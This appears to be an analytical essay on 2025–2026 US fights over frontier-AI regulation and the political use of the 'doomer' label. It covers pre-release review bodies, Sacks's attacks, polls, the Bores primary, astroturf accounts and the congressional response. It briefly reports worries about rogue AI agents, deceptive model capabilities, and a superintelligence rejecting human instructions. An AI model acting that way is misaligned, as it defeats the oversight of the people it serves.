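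Industry leaders then offered their own plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers pay for and the government oversees. The body would start with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of entering the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum led by the United States. All three plans targeted the few most powerful models.

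The lawyer Mark Thomas proposed a body modelled on FINRA before Hassabis did, in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Under Google's version, companies would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In July, Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported.

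Sacks sounded very different in August, when he responded to a post by Amodei on X. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on Sacks's podcast for turning the public against AI and wanting to dominate the industry. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down and help their smaller competitors. Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's answer in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Sacks compared any AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state office that issues driving licences and is known for long lines, and said it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He added that China would adopt no such constraint and would gain an advantage.

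Sacks also attacked the FINRA plan by name. He said that calling the body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf", because it would report to the government and approve models before release. He also said that Amodei and Hassabis were both "behind it" and that the plan would end in "pure regulatory capture". He may have changed his mind since July because he had studied the details, or because he now saw the plan as Amodei's.

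The comparison with the DMV is an accusation of delay. Nearly everyone who waits at a DMV eventually gets a licence, so the comparison implies that companies would eventually release their models. How close such a regulator would come to a ban depends on how long its reviews take. If a company submits a model thirty days before the planned launch and the testers meet their deadline, it may lose no time. If reviews take two years and models are out of date after one, no company could release a current model. Sacks warned of the second outcome by comparing the new body with the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration, which he said take "years" to approve products. Google's thirty-day limit directly addresses his objection, although an overworked regulator could miss it.

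Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that regulation is not the main reason for concentration in the car industry. He also noted that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. His examples are a better reply to the charge of regulatory capture than to the charge of delay, because restaurants don't have to submit each new dish for approval.

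Sacks kept alleging regulatory capture as the proposals grew stricter. On 13 September he asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, and contrasted the companies with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted AI development shut down, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. On 30 November Amodei called for compulsory testing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power to block a model's training as well as its release. These measures go well beyond reporting, and an agency that often blocked training could halt development. Sacks could have called the proposal a ban with more justification than Andreessen Horowitz had in 2024, but he wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

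After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, they planned bills on independent testing and liability for harm. Sacks also predicted that they would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to suppress unwelcome opinions, ending in "a surveillance and censorship state". His prediction had some basis in the campaign of at least one incoming senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who had called for an agency that could block releases and order a shutdown, and for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum". El-Sayed says he advocates a ban, but Sacks's forecast was about censorship.

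### What the labels followed

| Rule or plan | Strength | What opponents or commentators called it | Grade of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Reporting | "Regulatory Cage", "regulation run amok" | None in the published columns |
| SB 53, 2025 | Reporting, published safety plans | Part of a "state regulatory frenzy" | None found |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compulsory testing before release | Unclear | Not graded |
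| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Liability | Unclear | Not graded |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Reporting, published plans, a limit on risky releases | "ideological and politically motivated" | None in the formal statement |
| White House review plan, 2026 | Government review before release | "AI doomer moment" | Naming, by a news site |
| SB 315, 2026 | Reporting, annual audits | Complaints about liability and standards | None found |
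| Amodei's and Hassabis's plans, 2026 | Review before release, power to block it | "DMV for AI", "regulatory capture" | None |

Wiener's two bills suggest that opponents use milder labels for weaker rules, since his reputation was the same both times. The rest of the table gives little support for this. Opponents used no harsher words for audits in Illinois than for safety plans in California. The plans to approve models before release were stricter than SB 1047, yet Sacks treated them as a scheme to sell AI.

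The author's associations don't predict the grade well either. Anthropic has closer financial and personal ties to EA than Wiener ever had, and opponents could have used those ties to present its proposals as a disguised halt. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was still attacking EA in September 2026 for promoting AI "doom". The associations seem to affect the kind of accusation more than its grade. Sacks accused donors of spreading doom, a company of seeking a monopoly and Democrats of planning censorship, even when the rules they wanted overlapped.

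Support from AI companies may explain more than either. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted SB 53 and SB 315, and company leaders wrote the approval plans. Opponents could easily suggest that the companies expected to profit from such rules, but would have struggled to persuade anyone that the rules were meant to end AI. Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, which made it easier to accuse that bill of being meant to end AI. The RAISE Act fits this pattern less well, because the committee that attacked it had industry money but didn't call it a ban.

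## What the label did to support for moderate rules

Calling a bill "doomer" could reduce support for it among voters, legislators or people at the companies it would regulate. An effect on one group may not carry over to the others, since a congressional aide may have heard the word many times and a voter may never have heard it applied to AI.

An experiment would be the best way to find an effect on voters. Researchers could describe Senator Hale's invented reporting bill to 2,000 people, then tell half that opponents think "the bill" would bury start-ups in paperwork, and give the other half the same objection with "this doomer bill" in place of "the bill". If support were 61 per cent without the word and 55 per cent with it, the word would probably be responsible, because chance seldom produces a gap of more than about four points between groups of 1,000. Other versions could measure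 association by mentioning Hale's donors, or equation by calling the bill a ban. Polls and election results are weaker evidence, since nobody controls which voters hear the word.

Evidence that the label affected legislators would be a changed vote, a co-sponsor who withdrew and gave the label as the reason, or a sponsor who stopped mentioning extinction to avoid it. Inside the industry, it would be employees or executives who dropped their support for rules, or kept quiet about it, because they didn't want colleagues to think they were doomers.

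### Polls of voters

The Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (February 2026). Opponents had by then been calling people AI doomers for almost three years, but had evidently not persuaded most adults that too much regulation was the bigger danger. The figure might still have been higher if nobody had used the word.

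In September 2026 David Shor, who runs the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, published newer results, which thezvi reproduced. Eighty per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action even after the pollsters had raised the risk from China. Shor's summary omitted the sample size and the full questions, and "government action" could mean anything from a reporting law to a ban.

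The 64 per cent figure weakens the case of opponents who use "doomer" to suggest that only a few odd people worry about extinction. But the question was easy to agree with, because respondents only had to think it somewhat likely that AI "could" pose such a threat.

Another national poll, publicised by the prediction market Polymarket, found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. That figure combines voters who would accept a month's delay for safety tests with voters who want every training run ended, so it can't show how many want moderate rules but reject a ban.

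| Pollster | Reported | Result | Policy in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 58% of adults concerned that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | Regulation in general |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | 64% say it is not good to build data centres rapidly | Data centres |
| Blue Rose Research | September 2026 | 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | None |
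| Poll publicised by Polymarket | Autumn 2026 | Nearly 80% favour slowing or stopping AI development | A slowdown and a halt, combined |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | Two-thirds of voters say AI will harm society more than help it | None |

None of these results concerns a specific duty to test models or report incidents, though most of the disputed bills contained such duties. Shor also ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, even after concern about it had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year.

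### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee, planned a campaign in which the word "doomer" would hardly matter. The Los Angeles Times reported that its advertisements would discuss subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, without mentioning AI if necessary. Crypto companies had used the same method in 2024. The committee's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, did warn against handing America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", but he said this to a newspaper, not in an advertisement.

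The committee's main target was Bores, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. It ran an advertisement attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* reported that current and former Palantir employees considered the advertisement highly deceptive, because the company had been much less involved with ICE when Bores worked there. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Other advertisements criticised Bores for taking donations from Palantir employees and getting help from rival AI committees.

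Some voters probably saw language from the doomer dispute in the mailers that Bores's campaign complained about. But the committee had more than $8 million to spend against him and put much of its effort into attacking him over Palantir. Its strategists seem to have thought that Manhattan Democrats disliked ICE more than they disliked people who fear AI.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, by 35 per cent to 39 with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer. Committees that favour AI safety had spent more than $19 million to help Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given Lasher's side at least $10 million, and the district's retiring congressman and Governor Hochul had endorsed Lasher.

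Bores's chances improved while the committee was attacking him. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, but in the May polls he was either ahead or no more than four points behind. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous and attracting donors, but they may also have lost him the seat, since he would have won if just over 2 per cent of voters had switched from Lasher to him.

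Even if the attacks decided the race, voters still chose a supporter of moderate rules. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. In his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the AI companies interested in the race, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

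*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks of committees spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. They largely avoided the autumn's close races, which received only 5 per cent of their direct spending. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by its rival, Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. The difference is weak evidence that voters preferred light regulation, because Leading the Future chose many candidates who were running in safe seats and often had little record on AI.

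Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 was conflated with "doomer" views to every degree, won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, the author of Colorado's AI law. Wiener had won elections in San Francisco for years, so his victory shows only that the label didn't stop him from winning there. Rutinel's victory is more informative because he made his work on AI laws central to his campaign in a closely contested district.

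### "Doomers are dumb"

Build American AI, the committee's nonprofit affiliate, has claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to sign them up, or roughly a dollar each. According to Nonzero, the group's director, Nathan Leamer, also portrays influential critics of AI negatively on Twitter.

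In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked the affiliate, Build American AI, to an X account called "Doomers are dumb". The account appeared in July 2025, ten days after the group filed its founding papers in Nevada, and at first posted ordinary jokes about dating. In October, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the account started posting constantly about AI. It often argued with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. The two accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

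Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete's summary of their report. The posts from "Jonathan Doomer" were the more disturbing. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", and others boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

The rifle post appeared two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry figures, including Chris Lehane of OpenAI, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane had helped set up Leading the Future but said he was no longer involved in its daily work, and his remark is not evidence that he knew about the account.

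If Lorenz and Johnston are right, an industry group was inventing the kind of extremist that others in the industry were complaining about. That weakens the claim that all the material behind the label came from ban advocates. But real ban advocates had also said quotable things, and a meme account probably reaches few people who aren't already following the argument.

Leading the Future issued a denial that spring on another subject. Johnston had found that the committee's affiliate was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics, and the committee replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. In June, OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it and that Brockman's donations were personal.

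### Legislators and White House officials

A legislator who drops a bill for fear of being called a doomer has good reason to give a different explanation, so public statements may not show the label's effect. In his SB 1047 veto message, for example, Newsom cited the bill's narrow coverage. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill usually leaves no record of that decision.

Leading the Future evidently hoped for that kind of silence. By June, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. Transformer compared the tactic with the crypto industry's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The industry's committee spent more than $40 million on that campaign, partly to warn other politicians. A legislator might well fear such a campaign, but she would fear the money rather than the label, since the committee could spend it on advertisements about Palantir or anything else.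 *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Brown won back a seat in the Senate in 2026, helped by voters' unease about data centres.

Several politicians the committee helped supported regulation anyway. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the committee's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and has said that AI could "destroy our kids". Hashim and Irwin found that the committee spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. These men either didn't expect the label to hurt them or thought voters would punish them more for doing nothing. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters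 on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending.

The best-documented defeats for moderate rules in 2026 happened in private. In May, David Sacks persuaded President Trump in a last-minute call to scrap an executive order requiring an extended government review of AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy, and at their urging Trump later signed a slimmer version. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk then stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Sacks may have used the word "doomer" on the call, but his access to the president probably mattered more than the label.

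*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. That personal objection resembles the label, and if Amodei seemed weird because of his reputation as a worrier, an advocate of testing lost some access as a result. But the same officials also disliked Anthropic for employing Democrats and "strange Californians", so the label may have added little.

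### Inside the AI companies

People who work on AI know the word best and seem somewhat wary of its associations. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said of effective altruism (EA), "I don't identify with that terminology," although her husband had once helped to run the movement's largest funder. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said EA was "not a theme" of the company. Both may have been describing their views accurately, but the name had clearly become a burden. Even as it seemed to distance itself from the movement's name, Anthropic kept supporting audit and transparency laws.

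thezvi thinks that AI companies, and Anthropic especially, discourage current employees from discussing extinction in public, mainly through cultural pressure. Fear of being called a doomer could be part of that pressure. A company preparing to sell shares would have an obvious reason for discretion even if the word did not exist.

Employees objected more openly in 2026. More than a thousand of them signed the July statement on slowing AI development. OpenAI's staff also objected to Brockman's political spending after the Bores race, and he withdrew a planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. He had already given it $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the committee's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again. The campaign against Bores, a moderate legislator, therefore cost the campaigners money. But the employees were angry about the attack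 on Bores, and might have been just as angry if nobody had used the word "doomer".

### September 2026

The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed Washington when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew 173 million views within about two weeks, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, supported him publicly and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

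Four days later Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development, which included a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Altman endorsed the call. Its request for a slower pace went beyond moderate rules, but outside evaluation is a moderate rule.

Opponents treated the whole proposal as a doomer plot. The newsletter Dossier described Amodei, Altman and their "allies in the AI doomer world" as seeking control over AI, and dismissed the evaluators as "likeminded members of the San Francisco AI safety gang". It accused them of wanting "unilateral disarmament", but also complained that they wanted a global deal with China, which would not be unilateral. Its main charge was that Amodei and Altman were building a cartel, so the article portrayed its targets as wanting both to disarm and to dominate the market.

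Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that Sacks told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". In the same interview, Sacks warned that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development". Amodei had asked for slower development, which Sacks clearly equated with a pause of all development, without calling anyone a doomer. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

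The Defense Department joined in by posting a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism" while Trump was calling predictions of an AI takeover a hoax, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). In a memo that then circulated in the White House, a Trump political adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named both Amodeis among the people who built the network, and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, noted that some Democrats and people in Silicon Valley also dislike the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told them that the movement's claims about AI safety are "bullshit".

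### Was the backlash coordinated?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that people connected with the industry had produced much of the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts spreading the message, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called EA a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". Use of all nine rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. The accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and Sacks's podcast, along with other groups that campaign against regulation.

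The study is good evidence that organisations with money at stake posted heavily, but weaker evidence that they coordinated, because critics who had never spoken to each other would also have started posting when Coxon's resignation became famous. Johnston searched for accounts that were promoting the attacks, so he was bound to find a cluster of them. Shared drafts, payments or identical phrases posted before the news broke would be stronger evidence of coordination. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the industry, and co-wrote the report on "Doomers are dumb", so the two investigations aren't independent.

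Johnston included evidence against his own theory. Some of the most active accounts belonged to people with no known industry ties, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who consider fears about safety to be industry hype. He also conceded that well-funded groups were trying hard to publicise AI risk. An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. This is independent evidence that the group was willing to pay for posts, though these were about China.

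### What Congress did next

Johnston thought the backlash was working "in many ways" because the White House had adopted it. But concern kept growing in Congress. By 14 September, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Later that month or soon after, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where Josh Hawley displayed a slide about the Hugging Face attack. An observer quoted by thezvi thought every senator present wanted both stricter liability and new legislation. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. The observer was delighted and may have overestimated the senators' agreement. Senators who choose to attend such a hearing are also more likely than others to be worried.

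The executive branch also moved slightly toward moderate rules. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up AI incident reporting. Dossier had praised Michael a few weeks earlier for attacking effective altruism by name. Officials who despise the movement can evidently still carry out moderate rules it has supported, such as incident reporting.

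Democrats won Congress in November, and some members read the result as a mandate. Greg Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". In response to such hopes, Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said no AI bill could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, an obstacle that exists whether or not a bill's sponsors are called doomers.

Sacks did not soften, but he did describe a fear that many of the people he calls doomers would share. In a clip that supporters circulated on 1 December, and that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduced, he said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein".

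### Why September can't settle the question

Support for AI rules seems to have grown during the weeks when opponents used the word most. This does not show that the insult failed or backfired, because support might have grown more without it. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters favoured a testing law in August, and that the hacks and Coxon's warning would have raised this to 75 per cent by October, but the label lowered support by five points. An October poll would then find 70 per cent, a ten-point gain since August despite the label's effect.

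The timing is also misleading because alarm about AI caused the insults. In Johnston's own data, opponents attacked most heavily just after Coxon's posts spread. Comparing districts would not help much either, because political committees choose where to advertise, and in the autumn they mostly chose places where they expected to win.

The label's effect on support for moderate rules is hard to isolate because too much else was happening at once. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, months before the Hugging Face attack. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that by September 77 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. He also raised the possibility of an availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described as a process in which a claim seems more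 plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It could also have spread the word "doomer", and some readers may have learned of Coxon's warning from people who were mocking it.

The election results also reflect party politics. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A Texan who voted against Musk's candidates because her electricity bill had gone up may have no opinion about safety audits and may never have heard the word "doomer".
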